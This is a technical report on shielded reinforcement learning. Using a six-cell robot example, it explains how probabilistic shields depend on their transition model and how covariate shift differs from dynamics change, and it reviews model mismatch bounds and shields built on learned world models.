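# Covariate shift and dynamics change in shielded reinforcement learning

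## What does a shield guarantee, and what does it assume about its model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a reward and an observation of its new situation, and learns over many rounds which actions earn more reward. This works poorly when an error means a crash. Penalising crashes in the reward helps, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty, and even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to avoid the dangerous action.

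A shield is a component outside the agent that uses a model of the environment to block or replace actions the model predicts to be too dangerous, and otherwise does not interfere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on reactive systems to learning agents. Shielding is appealing because nobody has to understand the agent, which may be a large neural network, as long as the shield works, and whether it works depends on the model.

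### A robot on a line

A robot moves along a line of six cells, numbered 1 to 6, where cell 6 is a drop. It can try to step left or right. The step succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the robot slips one cell the other way. If it would move left from cell 1, it stays there. It earns a reward whenever it stands in cell 5, next to the drop. The line and its probabilities come from *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026). This report adds the drop, the reward and the risk limit below to make it a safety problem.

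This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It consists of states (the cells), actions (left and right), a reward and a transition law. The transition law, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Here P(5|4,right) = 0.75 and P(3|4,right) = 0.25. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, such as "always step right".

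### How the shield decides

A shield needs a safety property, a statement of what must not happen. On the line, the robot must not enter cell 6. Safety properties often have a time limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. For the robot, the limit is three steps, and the highest acceptable risk of entering cell 6 in that time is 20%.

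The shield then needs a violation probability for each action in each state. This is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, counting the action itself, if the agent behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The calculation runs backwards from the end. Write v_n(s) for the lowest achievable probability of a violation within n steps from state s. It is always 1 in cell 6, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. For every other state,

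q_n(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · v_{n−1}(s'), summed over all next states s'

v_n(s) = the smallest q_n(s,a) over all actions a

and the shield allows action a in state s if q_n(s,a) is at most the limit, usually written ε.

Suppose the robot is in cell 4 and the agent wants to go right. With probability 0.75 it reaches cell 5 and has two steps left. The safest thing to do there is to step back, which fails with probability 0.25 and sends the robot over the edge. If the step back succeeds, or if the robot had slipped to cell 3 in the first place, the drop is too far away for the steps that remain. The violation probability is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, just under the limit, and the shield allows the step. The same arithmetic for the other cells gives this:

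| Cell | Step left | Step right | What the shield does at a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | allows both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.047 | allows both |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.188 | allows both |
| 5 | 0.297 | 0.766 | neither action passes |

No action in cell 5 is safe enough, but the robot has to do something. A backup policy handles such cases by taking over when the shield rejects the agent's action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Communications of the ACM, mentions braking, landing, or allowing only the safest action available. On the line, the backup policy is to step left.

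A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. According to Könighofer and colleagues, pre-shielding is simple if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions but can be hard to implement otherwise. Post-shielding can be used almost anywhere but can interfere with learning, since the agent may credit its rejected action with a reward that came from the replacement. The choice between them makes little difference to the guarantee.

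In one of their demonstrations, an agent flies a delivery drone between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind displaces it. They looked 20 steps ahead and tried risk limits of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower limits gave fewer collisions during training. The agents allowed a little risk learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the agent allowed no risk, whose shield forced the drone into a long detour around the building.

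### Never, or rarely

Some shields guarantee that a violation will never happen. To build one, the designer drops the probabilities from the model, keeps only the possible outcomes, and treats the environment as an opponent who always picks the worst one. A state is dangerous if this opponent can force a violation from it, however far in the future, and the shield keeps the agent out of all dangerous states. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to look ahead with a car heading for a cliff, where the shield has to brake long before anything abnormal is visible.

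No such shield exists on the robot's line. Any step can slip, so an opponent could make the robot slip right every time, which makes every cell dangerous. Real systems with faulty sensors or gusts of wind often have the same problem, and the usual solution is the probabilistic shield above, which accepts a small risk. That shield must limit the risk over a finite number of steps. Given unlimited time, the robot will eventually slip enough times in a row to fall, whatever it does, so a limit on the risk over all time would block every action.

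The probabilistic guarantee limits the risk of each decision separately to 20% over the next three steps, assuming the agent behaves carefully after that decision. But nothing makes the agent do so. Consider a robot that heads right whenever the shield permits it and steps back from cell 5 only because the backup policy forces it to. Starting in cell 4, it falls with probability 0.19 within two steps, 0.33 within four and 0.44 within six, even though the shield works as designed and its model is perfect.

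The standard probabilistic shield, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), compares each action's risk with that of the safest alternative. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that local shields of this kind do not bound the probability of a violation over the whole run. It also proves that no shield can both guarantee such a bound and leave every safe policy untouched. A shield can guarantee the bound if it restricts some safe policies. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking how much more violation probability it can allow the agent and keeping the total under the limit.

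### Relative to the model

All of these guarantees, strong or weak, "are always relative to the world model", as Könighofer and colleagues put it in the key points of their article. The calculation above uses the model's transition probabilities, P(s'|s,a). If these differ from the real probabilities, the calculation is still correct, but the robot may still fall. Jansen and colleagues present this dependence as a strength, because the verification is rigorous enough that the validity of the result depends only on the quality of the model. The method moves all of the uncertainty into the model, which is useful only if somebody then examines the model.

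How much the model has to get right depends on the guarantee. An absolute shield needs a complete list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so Alshiekh and colleagues require a conservative abstraction of the environment, which errs toward including too many outcomes. A probabilistic shield also needs the probabilities, and small errors in them can matter. If a step left really succeeds with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75, stepping right from cell 4 carries a risk of 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. This is over the limit, but a shield that still assumes 0.75 for the step left allows it.

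### Where the model comes from

Early work on shields mostly assumed that the transition probabilities were known, but in practice they rarely are. An expert can specify which cells are adjacent, but not how often a particular robot slips on a particular floor, so the probabilities have to be estimated from recorded transitions. The obvious learned model is a table of frequencies. If the robot tried to step left from cell 5 a hundred times and succeeded 75 times, the table gives that step a 0.75 probability of success.

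Frequencies from finite data are almost never exact, as Kurečka and colleagues point out, and an error of five percentage points is common after a hundred tries. The last calculation showed the effect such an error can have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this effect on variants of three small environments (a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a version of Pacman), drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields built on plain frequencies often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even while the agents using them earned good rewards. The safety rates come from 15 test episodes per configuration and three random seeds, so the exact values are imprecise, but the direction agrees with the theory.

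The remedy is an interval model, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of one value. The shield then assumes the worst values within the bounds. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed dataset. For a pair of state and action that occurs N times in the data, they put a margin of

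η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

on either side of the estimated probability. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. The number δ_T is the accepted chance of error for a single transition, which they obtain by dividing the accepted chance of error for the whole model, δ, by the number of transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true probability then lies inside its interval, and every action that the shield allows really does meet the limit.

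The robot can act from five cells, with two actions in each and two outcomes per action, which gives 20 transitions. With δ = 0.1, the value Galesloot and colleagues use in their experiments, δ_T is 0.005, and 300 visits to each state-action pair give a margin of 0.10. An estimate of 0.75 then becomes the interval from 0.65 to 0.85, the same one Kurečka and colleagues chose for their line. In the worst case, the step right from cell 4 reaches cell 5 with probability 0.85 and the step back fails with probability 0.35, for a risk of 0.2975. In the best case, the risk is 0.65 × 0.15 = 0.0975. The shield that uses single values allowed this step, but the cautious one blocks it.

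More data would settle the question, but slowly, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times the data. The robot needs almost 20,000 visits to each of the two pairs involved before the worst-case risk for this one step drops below 20%. With less data, the margin grows quickly. If the recordings contain just three attempts to step left from cell 5, the interval for that step covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and the worst-case risk of going right from cell 4 rises to about 0.85.

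A shield can therefore block an action because it is dangerous or merely because it has not been tried often enough. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) keep updating the intervals while the agent learns, and they note that the shield cannot distinguish between these cases. In their aircraft environment, the agent settled early on a mediocre route. Its visits made that route look safer than the less explored ones, and the shield then kept the agent on it. As a result, the cautious shields did not always produce the safer policies.

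The interval guarantee also depends on assumptions. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and needs to learn only their probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't need that knowledge if they know a minimum probability for every possible transition. Brorholt and colleagues state that their environment is static, which Hoeffding's inequality also requires because it applies to repeated draws from one fixed distribution. With high probability, the intervals contain the transition probabilities that produced the recordings. The open problems that Könighofer and colleagues list for the field include obtaining a reliable model and keeping the guarantee when the environment changes.

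An improving policy can cause covariate shift by taking the agent into states and actions that the recordings barely cover. For example, the robot may learn to work beside the drop, where the transition probabilities are the same as before but there is little data to estimate them from. The probabilities themselves can also change, which is called dynamics change. For example, wind might reduce the success rate of a step left from 75% to 55%.

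## What separates unfamiliar states from changed transitions?

A recorded transition has three parts: the state the robot was in, the action it took and the state it reached. How often a given transition appears in the records depends on how often the policy takes that action in that state, and on how often that action then leads to that next state. The share of records that go from s through a to s' is therefore a product:

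p(s,a,s') = d(s,a) · P(s'|s,a)

Here d(s,a) is the state-action distribution, the share of all steps in which the policy takes action a in state s, and P is the transition law. If 20% of the robot's steps are attempts to go left from cell 2, and a quarter of those slip, 5% of the records are slips from cell 2 to cell 3.

Suppose that share later rises to 9%. One explanation is covariate shift, in which d changes and P stays the same. The robot now spends 36% of its steps going left from cell 2 and still slips on 25% of those attempts (0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09). The other explanation is dynamics change, in which P changes for at least one pair of state and action. The robot attempts the move as often as before but now slips on 45% of attempts (0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09). Both explanations give the same share of slips, but dividing slips by attempts distinguishes them, because the robot attempted this move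 in both periods.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step more finely, into the initial state, the observation, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the transition and the reward. They define a transition-dynamics shift the same way as above. They treat a change in the visited states as a consequence of learning or of a change in one of these five components. They also warn that neither poor data coverage nor an inaccurate model is evidence that the environment has changed.

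### The same split in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label Y from an input X. A transition model does the same, with the state-action pair (s,a) as X and the next state s' as Y. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so dynamics change is concept shift in a transition model.

A covariate is an input variable. Researchers usually trace the term "covariate shift" to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The paper deals with cases such as sample surveys, where the inputs are distributed differently in the sample than in the whole population.

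*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with a program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from age. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well, the covariate shift is harmless. If it starts to see patients much older than any in the training data, this is still a covariate shift, but the predictions may be badly wrong. A new microbe that is especially severe in children would be a concept shift, because a child of the same age would now face a different risk.

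Terminology varies between authors. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) says covariate shift is often called "virtual concept drift", and reserves "pure covariate drift" for a change that leaves P(Y|X) the same. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) uses "concept shift" for a change in P(X|Y), because he studies problems where the label causes the input, as flu causes its symptoms. In a transition, by contrast, the state and action come before the next state, so P(s'|s,a) is the natural quantity to monitor.

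### Two stories about the wind

Suppose the recordings from the robot's line contain only steps it took in cells 1 to 3, because an engineer put the robot back whenever it slipped into cell 4. They give the same success probability as before, 0.75, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.85. The designer assumes all cells behave alike and uses the same numbers for cells 4 and 5.

The shield now has a stricter limit, a 15% chance of falling within two steps. A robot that keeps stepping left from cell 4 falls in that time only if it slips twice. The model puts this risk at 0.25² = 0.0625, or 0.35² = 0.1225 with the worst values in the interval, so the shield accepts the plan. (The earlier limit of 20% over three steps gives the same result, since the robot needs an even number of steps to get from cell 4 to cell 6.)

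Then the policy improves and the robot starts working in cells 4 and 5, where a wind blows toward the drop. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, the wind moves 0.2 of probability to the right-hand neighbour, so a step left succeeds with probability 0.55 and slips with probability 0.45. The true risk from cell 4 is 0.45² = 0.2025, more than three times the single-value prediction and a third over the limit. Using the interval does not correct this, because 0.55 lies outside it. Stepping left is still the safest move in cell 4, so a shield with a more accurate model could not offer a safer one, but it would no longer classify cell 4 as within the limit.

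There are at least two ways this could have come about.

- **Story A:** The wind has always blown in cells 4 and 5 and nowhere else. The transition law is the same as ever, and the robot has moved into a part of it that nobody had recorded. This is covariate shift.
- **Story B:** There was no wind anywhere until yesterday, when it rose along the whole line. This is dynamics change. The robot has also moved to new cells, so covariate shift occurs as well, but it would have done no harm without the wind.

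The success probability of a step left under each story is as follows:

| Where and when | Story A | Story B | Do records exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 3, before yesterday | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |
| Cells 1 to 3, today | 0.75 | 0.55 | no |
| Cells 4 and 5, before yesterday | 0.55 | 0.75 | no |
| Cells 4 and 5, today | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes |

The two stories differ only where there are no records. Suppose the robot has tried to step left 40 times today in cells 4 and 5 and succeeded 22 times. The probability of that particular sequence of results is 0.55²² × 0.45¹⁸ under both stories, so it favours neither. Ten thousand more attempts in the same two cells would give a very precise estimate of the 0.55 but still wouldn't favour either story.

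Records from other states can help distinguish unfamiliar states from changed transitions. When the robot returns to cell 3, which the old data covers, and has to act there, the two explanations predict different success rates. Tests that separate them rely on this kind of overlap with the old data.

### Where no earlier data exist

Overlap can rule out story B, but it cannot establish story A. In a third possibility, story C, the wind rose yesterday but only in cells 4 and 5. Story C is a dynamics change, unlike story A, but in both stories steps in cells 1 to 3 succeed 75% of the time before and after. The two differ only in what would have happened in cells 4 and 5 before yesterday. The robot took no steps there during that time, and no data it collects from now on can show what would have happened. Evidence from outside the transition data might, such as a weather log or a physical reason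 why the edge should always be windy.

Calling a transition "changed" compares an old law with a new one. The old frequency table records no attempts for cells 4 and 5, so it is compatible with any success probability there. Chen and Xia (2026) prove the general version in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A conditional probability is determined only where its inputs can occur. If the new inputs include some that had no chance of occurring in the old data, the average of the old conditional probability over the new inputs is arbitrary. Any measure of concept shift that relies on this average is then undefined and cannot be estimated from samples.

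Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids the problem. They pair each new input with nearby old inputs using optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another over the shortest average distance, and compare the label distributions within each pair. On the line, this pairs cells 4 and 5 today with cells 1 to 3 in the old data. If a success and a slip count as one unit apart, every pair differs by 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, so the measure is also 0.20. It is well defined, and Chen and Xia use it to bound prediction error. But it has the same value in stories A, B and C, because it measures how far outcomes in the new region differ from those in the old one, whether the difference is between places or between times.

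### Noise and a badly chosen model

A model can also be wrong when nothing has shifted, most simply because of sampling noise. With no wind, a robot that tries to step left 20 times has about a 4% chance of succeeding 11 times or fewer. Eleven successes would match the 55% success rate in wind. With 100 attempts, the chance of 55 or fewer successes is below one in 10,000. More records of the same steps reduce the noise and make a real difference in the transition law clearer.

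More data of the same kind does not fix a model class (the set of candidate models) that excludes the truth. In story A, the designer's assumption that all cells behave alike was false from the start, but it caused no error while the robot stayed in cells 1 to 3, where a single success rate fits perfectly. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as the typical way covariate shift does damage, in which an over-constrained model may fit the data well in only some regions of the input space, and the inputs then move to other regions.

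Shimodaira showed that, in large samples, covariate shift changes the best way to fit a model only if the model class is wrong. The best method is then to weight each record by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target population to its frequency in the sample. If the model class is right, ordinary unweighted fitting is still best.

If 5% of the recorded attempts to go left had come from cells 4 and 5, a model with one success rate for the whole line would estimate it as 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.74. That is too high for a robot that now works only beside the drop, where the rate is 0.55. Shimodaira's weights would be 20 for the records from cells 4 and 5 and zero for the rest, which would bring the estimate to 0.55. A model with a separate rate for each cell would estimate 0.55 there without weights. In the actual example, there are no records from cells 4 and 5, so the weights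 cannot help because calculating them would require dividing by zero.

The model with separate rates at least shows where records are missing. Its interval for a step in cell 4 or 5 runs from 0 to 1, so the shield rejects the plan. The covariate shift in story A is dangerous because the designer reused a number from cells that behave differently.

A more flexible model gives no such protection in story B, because extra data from before the change only narrows the interval around the old rate. A million old attempts to step left from cell 3 would yield a very narrow interval around 0.75, while the true rate today is 0.55.

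### When one shift causes or imitates the other

In the formula at the start of this section, d depends partly on P, because the states that the robot visits next depend on the transition law as well as on the policy. After one more step, the share of robots in state s' is Σ d(s,a) · P(s'|s,a), summed over all state-action pairs. So if P changes, d usually changes too.

Suppose a rail at the edge keeps the robot in cell 5 when it would otherwise fall, and its policy is always to step left. In calm air, the robot spends about 3% of its time in cells 4 and 5 over the long run. With wind along the whole line, it spends about 29% of its time there under the same policy. Someone who looked only at the visited cells might conclude that the policy had become riskier.

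A variable missing from the records causes more trouble. Suppose the robot had a gauge that reported whether the wind was blowing, and the designer included this reading, w, in the state. In story B, the law P(s'|s,w,a) would then have been the same all along: a step left succeeds 75% of the time in calm air and 55% of the time in wind. Yesterday the robot met windy states for the first time, which is covariate shift. Without the gauge, the same event is a dynamics change, because the model sees only

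P(s'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,w,a) · P(w|s,a), summed over the values of w

and this average moves whenever the wind becomes more or less common.

The average success rate can also change because the policy changes. Suppose the wind has always blown in the afternoon and never in the morning. An early policy works only in the morning, and its steps left from cell 3 succeed 75% of the time. A later policy works all day and takes half of these steps in the afternoon, when they succeed 55% of the time, so its success rate is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.65. The recorded success rate for the same action in the same cell falls, although the weather pattern hasn't changed. This is covariate shift if the state includes the time of day, but it looks like dynamics change if the state leaves it out.

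The standard model for such cases is a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, whose transition law depends on a quantity the agent cannot observe. For any fixed value of that quantity, it is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) builds a shield on this model for robots when friction, mass or gravity differs between episodes. The agent has to infer the hidden value from the transitions it observes. The parameter can also drift within an episode, as in the version of the model that *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses for agents working with unfamiliar partners.

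*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes the same problem in supervised learning. If a hidden variable U influences only the inputs X, a change in U's distribution causes covariate shift and leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. If U influences both X and Y, the same change can cause covariate shift and concept shift at once. P(X,Y|U) stays fixed in both cases, but nobody can see this in the data because U is unobserved. Wind on the line is the second kind of hidden variable, because it affects both where the robot ends up and how often its next step fails.

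Hidden variables can even conceal a change completely. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera mirrors the image. The image "left" appears 70% of the time in both periods, so the change can't be detected from the images alone until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

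Whether a disturbance changes the transitions also depends on how the action is defined. In results that Wibowo and colleagues take from a robustness benchmark, random noise added to the commands of a simulated running robot reduced its return by 34%, from 5,751 to 3,790. They class this as a change in the transition dynamics because, in their notation, a is the command before the noise. If a were instead the force that the motors deliver, the transition dynamics would be unchanged, and the noise would change only which actions the robot carried out.

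### Is the distinction arbitrary?

The difference between a covariate shift and a dynamics change depends on how the state is described. Installing a wind gauge, for example, can turn a dynamics change into a covariate shift by adding wind to the state. But the designer has to fix the description before building a shield, because the shield's guarantee is relative to the model. Once the states are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether a step left from cell 3 succeeds as often today as it did last week, whatever the cause.

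Some descriptions of the state are better than others. If a designer added the date and time to the state, every change in the world would be covariate shift, because the transition law for each moment would be fixed and the robot would only be reaching new moments. But the data would cover no future state, so the model could predict nothing about tomorrow without assuming that tomorrow resembles today. The designer would then still have to ask whether the dynamics had changed. A learned model is useful only because it treats some past situations as the same as future ones, and dynamics change occurs when it is no longer correct to do so.

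The robot's risk of falling also differs between the stories. A robot that starts in cell 3 and keeps stepping left falls within three steps only if it slips three times in a row. Under the model, this risk is 0.25³ = 0.016. In story A, where the step from cell 3 is still calm, the true risk is 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.051. In story B, it is 0.45³ = 0.091. The old records from cells 1 to 3 are still correct in story A but wrong in story B, so what to do with them depends on which story is true.

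The distinction between stories A and C is harder to defend, because they make the same predictions about every step the robot could take from now on, provided the wind stays as it is. They still differ, because a wind that rose yesterday may well drop tomorrow, while a permanent feature of the edge will not. For cells 4 and 5, transition records alone support only the claim that the model's success rate for a step left is wrong there today, not that the environment changed or that it has always been like this.

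## Why does an improving policy leave the region its model knows?

An agent can earn more reward only by acting differently. Its average reward per step is the sum of d(s,a) · r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where r(s,a) is the reward for the pair and d(s,a) is the state-action distribution. If the rewards stay the same, this sum can rise only if d changes, so every improvement involves some covariate shift.

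Model-based learning turns this into a loop. One policy collects data, the designer fits a model to them, and planning in the model produces a better policy. That policy visits other states, which the data cover less well. The recordings from the robot's line cover cells 1 to 3, but the reward is in cell 5. If the model assumes that every cell behaves like the first three, planning will send the robot to cell 5, where in story A the wind has always blown.

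### What the mismatch costs

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter learning aerobatics. Engineers fit a model to an expert's flights, which stay close to the ideal path. The policy computed from this model then drifts into conditions the expert never met, where the model is inaccurate, and the helicopter flies badly.

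Their first theorem covers the simplest procedure, which they call Batch. It samples pairs of state and action from a fixed exploration distribution ν, fits the best available model, computes the policy π̂ with the lowest cost in that model, and stops. For any other policy π′,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε_model

Here J is a policy's expected total cost in the real system, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. ε_plan is the amount by which π′ outperforms π̂ inside the model, which is small if the planning was good. The model error, ε_model, is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next states, averaged over ν. The scale factor H is γ times the range of the cost per step, divided by (1 − γ)².

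The remaining quantity, c, is the mismatch coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the policy's visit frequency to the frequency in ν. It equals 1 if the two frequencies match for every pair, and it is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the data cannot contain.

Suppose attempts to step left from cell 5 make up 2% of the recorded steps. The model gives them a success probability of 0.75, the true value in the wind is 0.55, and the model is right about everything else. The success and failure probabilities are each off by 0.20, so the error for this step is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The average error on the training data is then 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, which looks very good. An improved policy that makes this move on 30% of its steps has a mismatch coefficient of at least 15, and the model's average error on that policy's steps is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

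With a cost between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.95, H in the theorem is 380. We assume perfect planning and let π′ be the policy that collected the data, so c(π′) = 1. If the new policy also had a coefficient of 1, the theorem would limit the extra cost to 380 × 0.008 = 3.04. With a coefficient of exactly 15, the limit is eight times as high, at 24.3. The total discounted cost can never exceed 20, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. For the recordings from story A, which contain no steps from cell 5, the coefficient is infinite.

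No method can avoid c(π′), because no method can expect to match a policy that spends its time in states the data don't cover. Batch's real drawback is its dependence on c(π̂), since the new policy isn't known when the data are collected. Ross and Bagnell expect this coefficient to be large in practice. The model may badly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and planning, which seeks low predicted costs, can then lead the policy there.

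Suppose the recordings contain only three attempts to step left from cell 5 in the wind. With probability 0.55³ = 0.17, all three succeed, and a frequency table then puts the chance of a slip at zero. Cell 5 appears to offer reward without risk, so the plan sends the robot there. With probability 0.45³ = 0.09, all three fail, and the robot stays away. If there are many such places, the robot will mostly end up in those where the table underestimates the chance of a slip. It collects no more data in the others, so overestimates there can last.

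More data from the same ν reduces the error only toward that of the best model in the class, at a rate of about one over the square root of the number of samples. The mismatch coefficient multiplies the error that remains. Spreading the data evenly limits the coefficient. If each of the line's ten state-action pairs made up a tenth of the data, no policy could have a coefficient above 10. But this limit grows with the number of pairs, and to collect such data the designer must be able to put the system into any state, which usually requires a simulator.

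Control engineers have traditionally tried to collect data from the whole space before using a model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with reinforcement learning, where the data concentrate along the paths to one goal. They used data from the learning agent's own runs to train 50 models of a cart balancing a pole. As training continued, the models' error on a grid covering the whole space soon began to rise, while their error on data like the training data was still falling slowly.

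They also showed that a model's average error is a poor guide to the quality of decisions made with it. A controller that planned with one of their models scored 176. They lowered the score to 98 by changing only the model's last layer, even though the model's fit to held-out data from its own policy slightly improved.

Lambert and colleagues think a model's accuracy matters more on or near the best path than in places the agent may never visit, so the model need not be accurate everywhere. This is reasonable for a planner, but less so for a shield, which has to evaluate the actions the agent proposes, including untried ones.

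### Half of the new data from the current policy

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data while the policy changes. They adapt DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation learning algorithm. Each round starts with the current model and the policy computed from it. For each new sample, there is a 50% chance that the algorithm runs the current policy and records a transition from that run. Otherwise, it draws a state-action pair from ν and records the resulting transition. It then fits a new model to all the data from every round and computes the next policy.

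The coin toss removes the troublesome coefficient. Half of each round's data come from the current policy, so no pair can be more than twice as frequent in the policy's own runs as in the new data. In the example above, steps left from cell 5 would make up 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16% of the next round. The model's error on them would add 0.064 to the average error on that round, instead of 0.008, and the fitting procedure could no longer ignore it. The new guarantee is

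J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) · H · (ε_class + ε_regret)

where ε_class is the error of the best model in the class on all the data. The regret, ε_regret, measures how much worse the sequence of models predicted than the best single model in hindsight, and with a suitable fitting method it shrinks to zero over many rounds.

If the other half of the data, the samples from ν, shrank to a small fraction of the whole, the model could fit the current policy's data at their expense. The algorithm might then settle on a mediocre policy because its model is inaccurate where a better policy would go. Ideally, ν resembles the distribution of visits under a good policy, such as an expert's.

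The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to a random mixture of all of them, but not necessarily to the last one. When DAgger fails, no model in the class fits the combined data well, so the designer knows that a better class is needed. Batch can fail even when its training error is low, so the designer gets no such warning.

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. For ν, they used noise around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. The first task was to hover, and each method collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds. A harder version, also with 100 transitions per round, ran for 100 rounds and added a control delay that no model in the class could represent. The second task was to circle an axis four times with the nose pointing inward, with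 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds.

Averaged over 20 random seeds, DAgger had lower costs than Batch on both tasks with every version of ν. In each hover experiment, Batch did well with only one of the three versions, and nobody could have known in advance which. DAgger eventually hovered better than the expert, whose controller relied on a model that was accurate only near the hover position. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved for a while and then levelled off.

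The current policy has to run on the real system, mistakes included, which is a drawback when the system can do damage. A simulated helicopter can crash without harm, and the hover experiments also ended a training run whenever the helicopter strayed too far. In the example of the robot on a line, half of each round's data would come from a policy that might walk the robot off the edge. A shield could prevent that, but it needs a model too. The analysis assumes a single transition law throughout, so it covers covariate shift but not dynamics change.

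### A shield on a learned world model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) was an early attempt to build a shield on a neural network's model. The agent learns a world model, a network that compresses the agent's observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will develop. Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate several hundred futures. If too few of them stay safe, a backup policy, which the system must also learn, takes over.

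This shield assumes that the agent keeps following its own policy after the current action, so its estimate depends on how accurate the model is in the states that policy reaches. The shield on the robot's line instead assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action.

Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), an earlier version, proved a guarantee only for simulations with the true transition law and left learned models to future work. Theorem 2 in the later paper covers learned models, measuring their error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the step left in the wind, this distance is 0.20. If the distance is at most ε/n in every state, enough simulated futures will estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε. Dividing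 by n is necessary because the errors can add up with each step.

With ε = 0.1 and n = 20, the model may be wrong by 0.1/20 = 0.005 per step. For an accepted chance of error δ = 0.1, the theorem then requires about 600 simulated futures, which are cheap. The real data are the expensive part. Theorem 3 applies to a frequency table and requires

m ≥ (|S|² / α²) · ln(2|S||A| / δ)

visits to each relevant action in a state, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and α is the permitted error. With 10 states and 2 actions, this is 100/0.000025 × ln(400), or about 24 million visits. Covering all 20 pairs takes about 480 million, and somewhat more if the 10% chance of error is to hold for all ten states at once.

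Much of this requirement comes from a loose bound. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the number of possible next states can replace |S|. On the line, only two next states are possible, which reduces the requirement to about 700,000 visits per action. The margin formula that Galesloot and colleagues use for their interval model gives about 120,000 visits for the same precision. That is still 400 times the 300 visits that gave the robot's intervals a margin of 0.10.

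The condition in Theorem 2 is also slightly too weak. Suppose a step fails with probability 0.005 and the model predicts a probability of zero. Over 20 steps, the true risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 0.095, so the model's error is 0.095. The proof requires this error to be at most 0.05, because the rest of the 0.1 tolerance covers the randomness of the simulation. Halving the permitted error per step to 0.0025 fixes the proof but quadruples the number of visits.

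Ross and Bagnell's theorem uses the average error on the training data, so it needs the mismatch coefficient. Theorem 2 does not need one because it requires a small error in every state, but the learning loop does not produce data that would ensure this. Theorem 3 counts only actions that the policy takes with non-negligible probability, so when an improving policy begins taking an action it used to avoid, the count for that action may start from zero.

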